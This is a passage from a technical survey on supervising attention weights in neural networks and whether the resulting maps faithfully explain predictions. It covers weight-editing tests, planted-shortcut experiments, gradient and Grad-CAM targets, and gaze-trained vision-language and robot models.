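Masking one word at a time also misses combinations. When either of two features is enough for the prediction, as in the review with two damning phrases, removing one changes nothing. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a removal test then wrongly treats the removed feature as useless. The measure always selects the word whose removal lowers confidence most, however small the drop. In a sentence where "hurt" and "weakened" would each be enough for a negative label, that word might be a comma whose removal lowers confidence by 0.01.

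Other expressions convey an attitude only through several words together, such as the MPQA rationale "has no greater desire than". This could partly explain the poor MPQA result, since the most influential single word is a bad summary of what the network used in such cases. A fairer measure would also mask pairs and phrases, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

The choice of measure can also change which explanation is judged more faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which checks how well the summed importance scores of altered features predict the change in the model's output. They show that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" leaves several choices open, and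 that evaluators have to justify those choices by what the explanation is for. Someone looking for the one word that misled a classifier could reasonably use probes-needed, but it would be a poor choice for someone who wants to know whether the highlighted words were enough for the decision.

#### Words and weights

A more basic limitation is that masking changes the input, not the attention weights. Replacing "hurt" with an unknown word alters the vector at its position, the vectors at other positions and all the attention scores, so the drop in confidence measures the combined effect of these changes.

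In the network whose earlier layers copy one summary of the sentence into every position, supervision could put all the attention on "hurt", and masking "hurt" could change the summary and reverse the prediction. Probes-needed would then be 1, a perfect score. But moving the attention to any other word would leave the prediction unchanged, because "hurt" affects it through the summary, which is the same at every position.

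Trained attention is enough for a reader who only wants to know which word mattered, provided it still follows what the network relies on when the network departs from human reasoning. On GFBF, the network rarely seems to do so. After full training, a reader needs 1.55 probes to reach the rationale and 2.02 to reach the most influential word, so these are probably the same word in most sentences. A penalty that only taught attention to find rationales would produce similar figures. Measuring probes-needed only in sentences where the most influential word lies outside the rationale would reveal more, but Zhong and colleagues don't report this.

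### Changing the weights directly

To test the weights themselves, researchers can leave every word vector as it is, change only the attention and rerun the classifier. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with unsupervised networks that classify reviews and questions. They set a weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. If αₖ is the weight removed, hₖ its vector and m the average of the other vectors under the rescaled weights, the sum that reaches the classifier changes by

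αₖ (m − hₖ)

The change is small if the weight was small or if the other positions already contain much the same information as position k. The test can therefore detect the copying that masking misses.

In networks that apply attention to sentence vectors, the decision stayed the same for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, whether the largest weight or a random other weight was removed. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually that of the largest weight. Some of this stability is reasonable, because a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

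Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. Removing them in order of gradient often took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention. In every network that mixed information between words, the gradient order took fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without such mixing, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Zhong and colleagues' network has a recurrent layer that mixes information between words before attention combines them, so it is the kind on which attention did worse. Supervision may have corrected this on GFBF, and the same test would show whether it did.

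In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) edited attention by hand in an image classifier that weights its features with a 14 × 14 attention map. They redrew the maps for 1,000 photographs it had misclassified, so that the attention covered the correct object. In one photograph, the attention was on a football and the classifier predicted "soccer ball". When they moved the attention to the dog, the prediction changed to "Dalmatian".

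The edits corrected 168 of the 1,000 answers, so the map does influence the decision. But the correct answer was already among the classifier's top five guesses for 810 of the photographs, and a slight disturbance may have been enough to change some of those answers. A control with random edits would have shown how many. The other 832 answers stayed wrong even with attention on the right object.

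Mitsuhara and colleagues then used human-guided maps as training targets, with a squared-error type of penalty. They tested the supervised maps by removing and restoring pixels in order of attention. The supervised maps beat the unsupervised ones on both tests, for all three network sizes tried on bird photographs and all three tried on retinal scans. This supports the conditional view for images, but the evidence again comes from removal tests. The researchers had edited the maps before supervision and didn't repeat the edits afterwards.

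A literature search found no study that edits supervised attention weights after training and reports how the model's decisions change. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues restored attention heads' outputs in media bias classifiers, but this changes what a head passes on, not just where it attends. Editing the weights themselves would take little compute in a network with one attention layer, since it needs no retraining.

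Weights that affect the decision can still highlight irrelevant words. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) describes an experiment that added meaningless tokens to every text. The networks put more than half their attention on these tokens, in patterns that differed between classes. The attention pattern apparently encoded the label, so changing the weights would probably change the answer, even though the highlighted tokens contain no evidence. This can happen when the attention scores depend on the whole sentence, as they do in Zhong and colleagues' network. Training on human targets should make it less likely, because the penalty discourages attention to meaningless tokens.

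### Planting a known shortcut

Every test so far has to estimate what the network relied on. Researchers can avoid this by controlling which words predict the label. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles now predicted the label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using them.

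Their recurrent network with one unsupervised attention layer was over 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention was on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. The average share of attention on articles over 11 training runs was 10.3%. A reader of the attention maps would not have guessed what the network was doing. The recurrent layer had probably spread information from the articles to other positions.

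In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) provide a protocol that keeps most of the data natural. They insert invented tokens into copies of real texts and set each copy's label according to those tokens. In the hardest version, two tokens appear together and their order determines the label. The altered texts make the dataset 20% larger. To confirm that the model learned the shortcut, they check that it scores close to 100% on altered test texts while a model trained only on the original data scores 50%. They then measure how far down an importance ranking a reader must go to find all the planted tokens. This measure resembles probes-needed, except that the important tokens are known rather than estimated by masking. Bastings and colleagues applied the protocol to gradients and LIME but not to attention.

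#### Shortcuts and supervision

Some evidence suggests that supervising attention reduces reliance on shortcuts. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong and others studied classifiers that detect aggression in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. An earlier classifier often based its decision on words such as "a" and "on", which could lead it to label harmless users as aggressive. They trained a recurrent network's attention on words that experts had highlighted, again using forward KL but with λ = 4. Then they inserted one of six harmless words into tweets, chose the 800 most natural resulting tweets for each word, and counted how often the prediction changed to "aggression".

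| Inserted word | Changes without supervision | Changes with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| "on" | 40.3 | 23.2 |
| "da" | 21.5 | 12.4 |
| "into" | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| "of" | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| "that" | 13.1 | 9.0 |

The total fell by about 39%. In the masking test, the share of tweets in which an expert's word was the most influential rose from 50% to 69%. Supervision therefore changed both where the network attended and what it relied on, but it didn't remove the shortcut. The study doesn't compare the attention weights with the influence of the words, so we don't know whether attention revealed the shortcut in the tweets where the network still used it. If attention stayed on the experts' words in those tweets, the attention maps would not have shown the bias the researchers were looking for.

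*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) applied a KL penalty to networks trained on images with planted shortcuts. In one dataset, the colour of each handwritten digit reveals its label during training, but the colours are reversed in the test. Accuracy rose from 0.1% without the penalty to 64.9% with it. In another dataset, where a grey patch near the edge reveals the label, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 96.2%. The penalty acts on a class activation map, a heatmap computed for a given class from the network's features, not on attention weights.

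The grey patch lies away from the digit, so a map can show whether the network attends to it. But colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap on the digit would look right whichever one the network used. A penalty on location therefore can't fully separate them, although the researchers tried to favour shape by using the digit's outline as the target.

#### A test for supervised attention

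To test whether supervised attention is faithful, researchers would need to plant the shortcut outside the rationale. They could insert an invented token that predicts the label, leave the human highlights unchanged, and train with the penalty as usual. To make sure the network uses the token, they could follow Zhou and colleagues again and flip some of the original labels, with the token indicating the new ones. If they flip 20%, a network that ignores the token can't be expected to exceed 80% accuracy, so a network that scores 95% on a large test set must be using it.

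The ground-truth weight on the planted token is zero, so the penalty pushes attention away from it whether or not the network relies on it. If the network does rely on the token, a faithful attention map would have to show it. If the network kept using the token while its attention matched the human highlights, supervision would have made the map worse than no explanation, because a developer checking for shortcuts would see only acceptable evidence.

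Varying how reliable the shortcut is would also help. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images in each class and checks whether importance scores for real features fall as the classifier comes to depend on the block. With supervised attention, researchers could also vary λ to find out when the network stops relying on the shortcut and when it still relies on it but no longer attends to it.

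To tell what a transformer relies on, researchers would have to look at more than the supervised head. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) finds that a shortcut can change both where particular heads attend and how strongly their outputs favour one label. It therefore combines each attention weight with the head's effect on the label.

The search found no planted-shortcut test of this kind for supervised attention weights either. For now, the best evidence for the conditional view is the GFBF result. That result involves a small network, short rationales and a test in which human evidence and the network's own evidence mostly coincide.

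## The view that the target should come from the model's own behaviour

Human highlights record what a model should use, but some researchers argue that if the aim is faithfulness, the target should record what the model's output is sensitive to. Developers would measure how much the output changes when they change each word or image region, rescale these effects to sum to one, and train attention to match them.

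In the two-token example, where an earlier layer had copied token 1's value into position 2, the network could match a human target of (0, 1) while relying entirely on token 1. Deleting each token in turn gives the target (1, 0). A low divergence from this target means that the attention weight is mostly on the right token, but not that the weights produced the answer, since both positions hold the same value and any weighting gives the same output.

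A low divergence is only as informative as the measurement behind the target. Jain and Wallace used gradients and leave-one-out effects to test attention. If developers train attention to match one of these measures, agreement with it shows only that the training worked, so they need a different measure to test faithfulness.

Some penalties meant to make attention faithful take their target from neither people nor the model's behaviour. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a method by Chrysostomou and Aletras, from *Enjoy the Salience* (2021), that uses a KL penalty to pull attention towards scores from TextRank, an algorithm that ranks words using the text alone. Because these scores are computed without the model, attention that matches them is not evidence of what the model relies on.

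### Gradient maps as targets

*Explanation vs Attention* (Patro, Anupriy and Namboodiri, 2020) supervises a visual question answering network with Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap for a chosen answer. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the image features, averages it over all positions to get one weight per feature, and uses these weights to sum the features at each position. The paper computes the heatmap for the correct answer, since this is available during training.

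This target is only partly a record of behaviour. When the network answers wrongly, the heatmap shows what would support the right answer, not what led to the wrong one. The averaging also removes the network's own attention. In a network with one weighted sum c, let g be the gradient of the answer's score with respect to c. Ignoring the features' effect on the attention scores, the gradient at position j is αⱼg. Its average over n positions is g/n, because the weights sum to one, so the heatmap's value at j is

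(g · hⱼ) / n

A region can therefore get a high Grad-CAM score because its features would support the answer, even if the network gives it no attention and removing it would change nothing. This may make Grad-CAM a good training target for attention, but it is an imperfect record of what the network used.

Patro and colleagues argue that squared error is a poor penalty because the task loss also shapes attention, so attention shouldn't have to copy the heatmap exactly. They used an adversarial loss instead, in which a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish heatmaps from attention maps, and the attention module is trained to produce maps that the discriminator misclassifies as heatmaps. In the best version, the discriminator classifies each of the 196 cells separately. The last two rows of the table are controls with random targets, whose overlap with the attention was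 7% or 20%.

| Penalty | Rank correlation with human maps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 56.7 |
| Squared error | 0.268 | 60.8 |
| Adversarial, whole map | 0.290 | 62.3 |
| Adversarial, each cell | 0.307 | 63.6 |
| Adversarial, random target, 7% overlap | 0.121 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, random target, 20% overlap | 0.175 | 57.3 |

The random targets did much worse, so the content of the heatmaps mattered. Squared error still helped, and its weak gradient on positions with little attention may explain why it didn't help more. Patro and colleagues also tuned the weight of the adversarial loss, but don't say whether they did the same for squared error. They write that KL "completely fails" when the two distributions barely overlap, but they mean KL inside the adversarial training. They report no result for a direct KL penalty, whose gradient is strongest when the overlap is small.

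The adversarial loss is also a weaker constraint than a divergence computed for each picture. In the training algorithm as written, the discriminator receives the map without the picture or the question. An attention map could therefore pass as a heatmap by resembling a typical one, for example if the model learned which cells usually matter, even if it looked nothing like the heatmap for that picture.

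The study measured only how well the resulting maps agreed with human maps, although the target was meant to capture the network's behaviour. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports a rank correlation of 0.136 between human maps and heatmaps from another question answering model. If the target heatmaps in this study agreed with human maps about as weakly, the trained attention was more human-like than its target, and copying the target can't fully explain the improvement.

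### Learning from deleted words

Liu (2026), in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, measures sensitivity by deletion. The method, AttCal, needs no highlights and has no KL term:

1. Train a small feedback module on the labelled texts. It turns the language model's output into a single vector that reflects the text's class.
2. Treat the attention weights as probabilities, draw a few tokens and delete them.
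3. Measure how far the text's vector moves. The reward is this distance minus λ times any increase in the task loss.
4. Adjust the attention so that deletions with high rewards become more likely.

Liu describes a token's ideal attention weight as its share of the total movement, but maximising the reward doesn't produce those weights. If deleting token j moves the vector by Bⱼ, the expected distance is roughly Σⱼ αⱼBⱼ. Suppose three tokens have movements of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching attention to these shares gives 0.38, while putting it all on the first token gives 0.5. The reward therefore favours a single spike, whereas a KL penalty towards the same shares would be lowest when attention matched them. The deduction for task loss counteracts the spike, but it does so by penalising deletions of the words the answer depends on. The final attention weights depend on λ.

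AttCal was better than ordinary attention at finding useful words. When the model saw only the 5% of tokens with the most attention, accuracy averaged 70.9% over three datasets, compared with 61.9% for ordinary attention. Masking the top three tokens reduced the similarity between the original and masked texts' vectors by 25.8%, compared with 13.3% for ordinary attention, but training had rewarded AttCal for a similar effect. On 100 sentences from film reviews, AttCal's overlap with the words people highlighted was 0.68, compared with 0.43 for ordinary attention, although training used no human highlights. In sentiment analysis, the words that affect the model often seem to be the ones people would pick.

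There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about these figures. AttCal's accuracy on the same news dataset with the same base model is 92.1% in one of Liu's tables and 84.8% in another, with no explanation for the difference. The movements also come from the feedback module, which may be sensitive to different words than the classifier whose attention users see.

### Tying an explainer to a driving controller

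In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) use KL to connect two networks. The controller predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video, using attention over a 12 × 20 grid. The explainer writes sentences such as "The car slows down because the light is red". Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, froze it, and trained the explainer with the penalty

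λ Σₜ KL(controller attention ‖ explainer attention)

where t runs over the video frames. This is forward KL with the controller's attention as the target. They call it weak alignment. Under strong alignment, the explainer has no spatial attention of its own and works directly from the controller's attended features.

The explainer learned from descriptions of about 26,000 driving actions, written by people who watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Three judges then rated generated explanations for 250 video intervals. A majority of the judges accepted 66.0% of explanations with weak alignment, 64.0% with no alignment and 62.4% with strong alignment, so weak alignment led no alignment by five intervals. On CIDEr-D, which measures similarity to the human explanations, weak alignment scored 69.5 and no alignment 62.0, but the model that scored 69.5 also used a controller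 trained to have sparser attention. When both used the same controller, weak alignment scored 64.2, compared with 62.0 for no alignment.

A low divergence here means that the explainer attends where the controller attends. This can help the explainer generate relevant explanations. In one example, the controller attended to the vehicle in front, and the aligned explainers included it in their explanations, while the unaligned one generated an explanation that the car was turning right. But the target is an attention map, so any mismatch between the controller's attention and what actually determines its driving carries over to the explainer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attended regions may have no causal effect, and cite earlier work in which filtering out such regions removed about 60% of the strongly attended pixels. The explainer could also still generate the reasons a human observer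 would give, since observers wrote the training data. A better test would be to hide the vehicle in front and check whether the driving and the explanation both change.

### Applying human targets to gradients

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) keep the human target but apply it to gradients instead of attention. They argue that a network can attend to the right region without using it in its answer, for example when it answers "yellow" to every question about the colour of bananas. Their method, HINT, trains the network so that its answer is sensitive to the regions people marked.

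The network trained with HINT attends to a list of boxes around objects. HINT gives each box two scores. The human score compares the VQA-HAT map inside the box with the map outside it. The network score is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features. For every pair of boxes that the two scores rank in opposite orders, the loss adds the difference between the boxes' network scores. Unlike an attention penalty, this loss also trains the layers after attention.

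Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking loss to attention. In the VQA-CP dataset, the most common answers differ between training and test, so a network that relies on those that were common in training does badly.

| Training | VQA-CP accuracy (%) | VQA v2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 39.49 | 62.85 |
| Ranking loss on attention | 39.37 | 63.24 |
| Ranking loss on gradients (HINT) | 46.73 | 63.38 |

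HINT needed human maps for only about 6% of the data, but later researchers dispute that its gain came from better use of the image. A low HINT loss is closer to evidence of reliance than a low attention divergence, because the loss depends on the answer's score. However, the loss is also zero if every box has the same gradient, as in a network that ignores the picture, so a low loss does not guarantee reliance. HINT avoided that extreme, but it raised the correlation between gradient-based maps and human maps only from −0.09 to 0.18.

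Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes. Suppose an answer's score rises with the evidence up to a maximum of 1, and a region supplies three times the evidence needed to reach it. The gradient with respect to that region is zero, yet removing the region drops the score to 0.

To justify using gradients, Selvaraju and colleagues hid one box at a time and measured the change in the score of the predicted answer. These changes correlated at 0.48 with gradients and 0.10 with attention. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested the same kind of network in *Answer Questions with Right Image Regions* and reached the opposite conclusion. They ranked the boxes and kept only one slice of the ranking at a time. When they ranked by attention, accuracy fell steadily from the highest slice to the lowest. When they ranked by Grad-CAM, accuracy fell and then rose again, and the lowest slice gave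 higher accuracy than the highest.

Both results may be right, because the first study seems to have kept the sign of each change. Attention is never negative, so it can't rank a box that counts against the answer below a neutral one. In a second test, Liu and colleagues measured only the size of the change in the predictions, and attention did well.

Signs might also explain the odd Grad-CAM result. If these researchers summed gradients as HINT does, the direct effect through the weighted sum gives box j a score of αⱼ times the sum of the entries in g. The entries in g have the same sum for every box, so when that sum is negative, the most attended boxes rank lowest. A target distribution also can't contain negative values, so developers who build one from gradients have to decide how to handle evidence against the answer.

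### Reading attention without retraining the model

*Learning to Explain* leaves the classifier unchanged. For each token, its explainer, ExpNet, takes 24 numbers from the last layer of a frozen BERT. Each of the 12 heads supplies two of them, the attention from the special classification token to that token and the attention in the other direction. A small network turns these numbers into the probability that a person would highlight the token.

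*Learning to Explain* trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. On hate speech, ExpNet's F1 for agreement with human highlights was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 12 other methods. On judging grammar, it scored 0.468, compared with 0.356 for the best other method. Random highlighting scored 0.387 on the grammar task, higher than all 12 other methods, so ExpNet's lead over them there is less impressive than it looks.

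ExpNet can't distort BERT's decisions, but it learns to match a human-provided target, so these scores measure plausibility. If BERT relied on an irrelevant word, ExpNet's training would teach it to leave that word out of its explanation.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use a language model's own behaviour to learn how to estimate influence from its attention weights. They remove random parts of the model's input, measure how the probability of its response changes, and learn a coefficient for each attention head that helps predict these changes. For a new text, they estimate each part's influence by multiplying each head's attention weights by its coefficient and adding the results, with no further deletions.

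In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to image regions in models that write out their reasoning. They measure a region's true effect by blocking attention to it in every layer and head. For Qwen3-VL, agreement between estimated and measured effects was 0.72 for the learned combination, 0.64 for input gradients, 0.40 for attention averaged over all heads and 0.31 for random scores. The learned combination took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 2.80 seconds for gradients.

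Averaging the attention barely beats random scores in this test, while a learned weighted combination of it does well. Attention evidently contains a lot of information about what the model uses, but some heads contain much more than others. The test is somewhat biased towards the learned combination, which was trained with the same kind of blocking. Even so, developers who only want a faithful map may not need an attention penalty.

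### Moving targets and unwelcome maps

A target taken from the model's own behaviour can change as the model trains, unlike human highlights. Kim and colleagues avoided this by freezing the controller. Patro and colleagues recomputed their heatmaps as the network learned and had trouble getting training to converge, though they attribute this to the adversarial loss.

If developers measure each position's contribution to the answer as αⱼ(g · hⱼ), the target depends partly on the current attention weight αⱼ. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and contribute 1, 2 and 1 per unit of attention. Their contributions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives a target of 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. If attention moves to this target and the developers measure again, the second position's share rises to 0.63. Repeating the process pushes it towards 1, as long as the contributions per unit stay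 the same. A position that starts with almost no attention gets a target near zero, however useful it might be. The divergence can end up near zero even though the other two positions also held useful evidence.

Computing the target once from a finished model avoids this loop, but training on that target changes the model, so the target describes the earlier version. Developers would have to measure sensitivity again after training to check whether the attention is still faithful.

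An accurate target can also produce maps that users reject. In the beer reviews where only the articles predicted the label, a faithful map would highlight "the" and "a", but most readers would prefer one that highlighted words about flavour. The faithful map is more useful to a developer looking for shortcuts. However, the penalty won't remove the shortcut and could strengthen it by giving the articles more attention.

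The driving study may show this conflict mildly. Strong alignment kept the explainer closest to the controller's evidence, but the judges liked its explanations least, though in only four fewer of the 250 intervals than with no alignment. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where a stop sign *could* be. This is sensible when driving, but an empty roadside gives the explainer little to describe.

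## The view that the penalty is a training aid, and where its gains come from

Developers who only want a better model can ignore the dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. For them, the penalty is a way to add training information that the label lacks, because a highlight or gaze recording shows where a person found the answer. The penalty is worth adding if it makes the network more accurate, lets it learn from fewer examples or helps it with unfamiliar data, even if nobody looks at the attention maps.

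The view that the penalty is a training aid is the easiest to defend, because the only evidence it needs is an accuracy figure. Some earlier results support it. Zhong and colleagues raised accuracy by eight points on a corpus with only about 700 training relations, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's models improved on several visual tasks. Researchers go wrong when they treat such a gain as proof that the model now bases its answers on the right evidence, since a penalty can raise accuracy for other reasons.

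### Models trained on human gaze

The largest recent gains come from models that learn to attend where people look. *Gaze-VLM* uses videos from head-mounted cameras and recordings of the wearers' gaze. A vision-language model either describes what the wearer will do in the next two seconds, given five seconds of video, or describes the current activity, given three. The score measures how similar its description is in meaning to a reference generated by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

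The study adds an attention block after the image encoder and uses a reverse KL penalty to bring its attention weights closer to the gaze distribution. OpenFlamingo's prediction score rose from 0.653 to 0.751. Across five models, the gain was 0.089 to 0.105 for prediction and 0.049 to 0.069 for current activities. The models also kept most of their advantage on a different set of first-person videos. For single still images, the gain was only 0.012.

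With gaze training, the share of the model's ten most attended patches that lay in the gazed region rose from 42% to 68% on test videos, as intended. This shows that the training carried over to new videos, but it doesn't show what the descriptions depended on. A test for invented content gives slightly more direct evidence of that. An evaluator found invented content in 41 of 200 descriptions without gaze training and 28 of 200 with it, though a difference of that size could be chance.

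The new attention block doesn't explain the gain. Without the gaze penalty, OpenFlamingo with extra attention layers scored 0.632 in one test and 0.670 in another. The main target combines the gaze readings from the previous 200 milliseconds, and when the researchers used a single reading per frame instead, the whole gain vanished (0.651). The eye typically rests on one spot for about 200 milliseconds, so the two targets should often be almost the same. Reverse KL may be part of the reason, because it heavily penalizes attention where the target is close to zero, and a stray reading does more harm on its own than among several. The effect is still surprisingly large for a small change in the target.

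*Gaze-Regularized VLMs for Ego-Centric Behavior Understanding* describes a related design that also feeds gaze information into the attention queries. It reports an improvement of nearly 13% for prediction but only 2% for describing the current activity.

#### Robots

Two further studies apply the penalty to robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used another network to predict where a person would look, because robot datasets rarely include gaze. When the policy's attention was trained to match these predictions with a forward KL penalty, average success on four groups of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%.

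*GazeAct* uses real gaze, recorded from twenty people who operated a robot while watching its camera feed on a screen that tracked their eyes. This produced 12,000 demonstrations. The researchers tested the trained policies on 18 tasks with a real robot, making 100 attempts at each. Success rose from 48.1% to 58.6% overall, and each task improved by 3 to 25 points. Half the attempts involved changes such as moved objects or unfamiliar distractors, and the gain on those was about as large as under normal conditions.

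The simulated gains are less even. In the group that tests spatial instructions, average success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. Success fell on two of the ten tasks and stayed the same on four, three of which were already at 100%. About half of the total gain came from one task, picking up a bowl next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%.

Pani and Yang also report that attention moved closer to gaze. The share of the predicted gaze that falls on the model's ten most attended patches rose from 19% to 51%. Ten random patches out of 256 would contain about 4%, so attention agreed with gaze to some extent even before the penalty. These figures aren't comparable with the 42% and 68% above, which count patches rather than gaze. *GazeAct* presents only pictures as evidence of alignment.

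Closer agreement with gaze doesn't always help. Both robot studies got their best results with the penalty weight λ at 0.001. At 0.01 the benefit was nearly gone, and at 10 the success rate fell far below that of a policy with no penalty, to 41.6% in simulation and 38.0% on the real robot. The researchers conclude that gaze works best as weak guidance.

It is also unclear whether the policies use the supervised map. Both papers describe it as the attention of a single query that stands for the instruction. Pani and Yang build this query by projecting all the words into one vector, whereas in an ordinary transformer each word has its own query. If no layer uses the combined map to gather visual information, the map can't explain any of the policy's movements, however closely it matches human gaze. The penalty could still improve the policy by changing the key vectors and the layers that produce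 them, so an unused map wouldn't matter to a developer who sees the penalty as a training aid.

Pani and Yang wrote or co-wrote all four of these gaze studies, so it would be useful to see another group get similar gains.

### Gaze compared with other targets

Both robot studies also trained policies with other targets. The table gives success rates (%) for six tasks on the real robot and for the spatial tasks in simulation.

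| Target | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 59.5 | 85.9 |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5 | – |
| Gaze predicted from video | 67.2 | 95.5 |
| Gaze predicted from single frames | – | 86.3 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 | – |
| Even over all patches | 49.5 | 57.1 |

Uniform and central targets did worse than no penalty, so the gain must depend on what the target contains, not just on penalising attention. The single-frame predictor is a stricter comparison because its targets also have peaks that depend on the image, and it made almost no difference. For developers without eye trackers, the most useful result may be that predicted gaze gave more than half the gain of recorded gaze on the real robot.

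However, an even target is a poor substitute for a neutral one because it pulls attention off the objects the robot has to handle, so any sensible target should beat it. The real-gaze targets in *GazeAct* partly share this problem. The operator watches one camera at a time, so the researchers must estimate where the gaze point would appear in the other views. In a test on five tasks, this failed for the wrist cameras in 20 to 30% of cases, and the researchers then used a central target, the kind that lowered success in the table. Better transfer between cameras might increase the gain.

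### Uneven gains in text classification

For text, the broadest test is by Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They trained four transformers of similar size, BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with and without attention supervision. The six datasets gave 14 versions of the tasks:

- detecting arguments, with test topics that were either familiar from training or new
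- sentiment in film reviews
- hate speech, with rationales that combined the annotators' highlights by union or by intersection
- inference between sentences, from e-SNLI
- eight simple grammatical tasks, such as detecting whether a sentence names a person

They supervised the last layer with binary cross-entropy between the attention weights and a mask of zeros and ones. Each figure is an average over three runs. The last four rows of the table give the relative change in F1.

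| | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task versions with an average gain, out of 14 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Gains that were consistent across runs | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Arguments, familiar topics | +1% | −7% | +1% | −1% |
| Arguments, new topics | +14% | −7% | −3% | −3% |
| Hate speech, union of highlights | +1% | +7% | +22% | +2% |
| Inference between sentences | 0% | 0% | −2% | −1% |

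Each model improved on about half the task versions, and most of the gains were small. A gain counts as "consistent" if its 95% interval is entirely above zero, although Kamp and colleagues warn that three runs are few for such an interval.

BERT's 14% gain on new topics is the most impressive result. It raised F1 from 0.692 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 that supervised BERT reached on familiar topics. Supporters hope for this kind of transfer, but the other three models got worse on the same task. ModernBERT's 22% gain on hate speech is larger, but its F1 started at only 0.499 and ended at about 0.61, below BERT's 0.660 without supervision. The researchers mostly kept default training settings, so some of the gains may come from making up for poor tuning. Poor tuning may also explain the failures, because the loss formula has no adjustable λ and the penalty had the same strength for every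 model and task.

The argument data could also inflate the gain, because the attention target reveals the label as well as the location of the evidence. The marked words are the argument itself, so a sentence without an argument has no marked words. Matching the target may therefore have helped BERT partly by teaching it the label a second time.

For hate speech, every model did at least as well with the union of the annotators' highlights as with the intersection. This goes against Zhong and colleagues' advice to mark as few words as possible, though they were trying to make attention faithful and this comparison measures accuracy.

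#### Inference, transfer and small datasets

Earlier evidence for inference came from Stacey and colleagues, who improved BERT's performance by 0.4% by supervising three of its attention heads. Kamp and colleagues cite this study as finding improvements both on its training dataset and across domains. Their own result for BERT on e-SNLI doesn't contradict it, because their interval, from a loss of 0.5% to a gain of 1.2%, includes a 0.4% gain.

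e-SNLI has about 550,000 training examples, so highlights may add little to what a model learns from the labels. The much larger gain on Zhong and colleagues' small corpus fits the idea that the penalty helps most when labels are scarce, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Highlighting can double annotation time, so a fair test would also compare a set of highlighted examples with up to twice as many examples with only labels.

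Other work on transfer is less encouraging. Kamp and colleagues report that *Explanation regularisation through the lens of attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2025) found that guiding a model with rationales doesn't necessarily improve classification outside the training domain. They also cite a 2024 study by Kozlova and others that used eye-tracking data to help models work out what pronouns refer to and mostly found no improvement.

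### Why sufficiency doesn't identify useful rationales

Kamp and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether sufficiency can predict which rationales are worth training on. They measured sufficiency as how much confidence in the correct label the model loses when it sees only the rationale. A low score is supposed to show that the rationale contains what the model needs, and they expected supervision to help most where scores were low.

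Across datasets, BERT showed a hint of this, with a correlation of −0.49 between the score and the benefit of supervision, but with only six datasets the correlation was far from significant. For individual texts, the pattern was mostly reversed. On the task where supervision helped BERT most, the supervised model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the 10% of texts with the highest scores than on the 10% with the lowest. On the task where supervision helped least, the gap was 15 points. The corresponding gaps for GPT-Neo were 75 and 38 points, while the differences for Pythia and ModernBERT were small.

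They conclude that sufficiency depends more on how the rest of the text interferes with the rationale than on how informative the rationale is. In one of their examples, the rationale is "the greatest family-oriented", from a positive film review. The model is more confident in the positive label when it sees only these words than when it sees the whole sentence, because the other words push the prediction away from the positive label. This makes the sufficiency score negative, which looks like an excellent result.

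The connection between high scores and correct answers is partly built into the measure. Confidence on the rationale can't be less than zero, so if the score is above 0.5, confidence in the correct label on the full text must also be above 0.5. With two labels, the prediction is then correct. By the same reasoning, the prediction must be wrong if the score is below −0.5. Kamp and colleagues observe exactly these thresholds for BERT on arguments.

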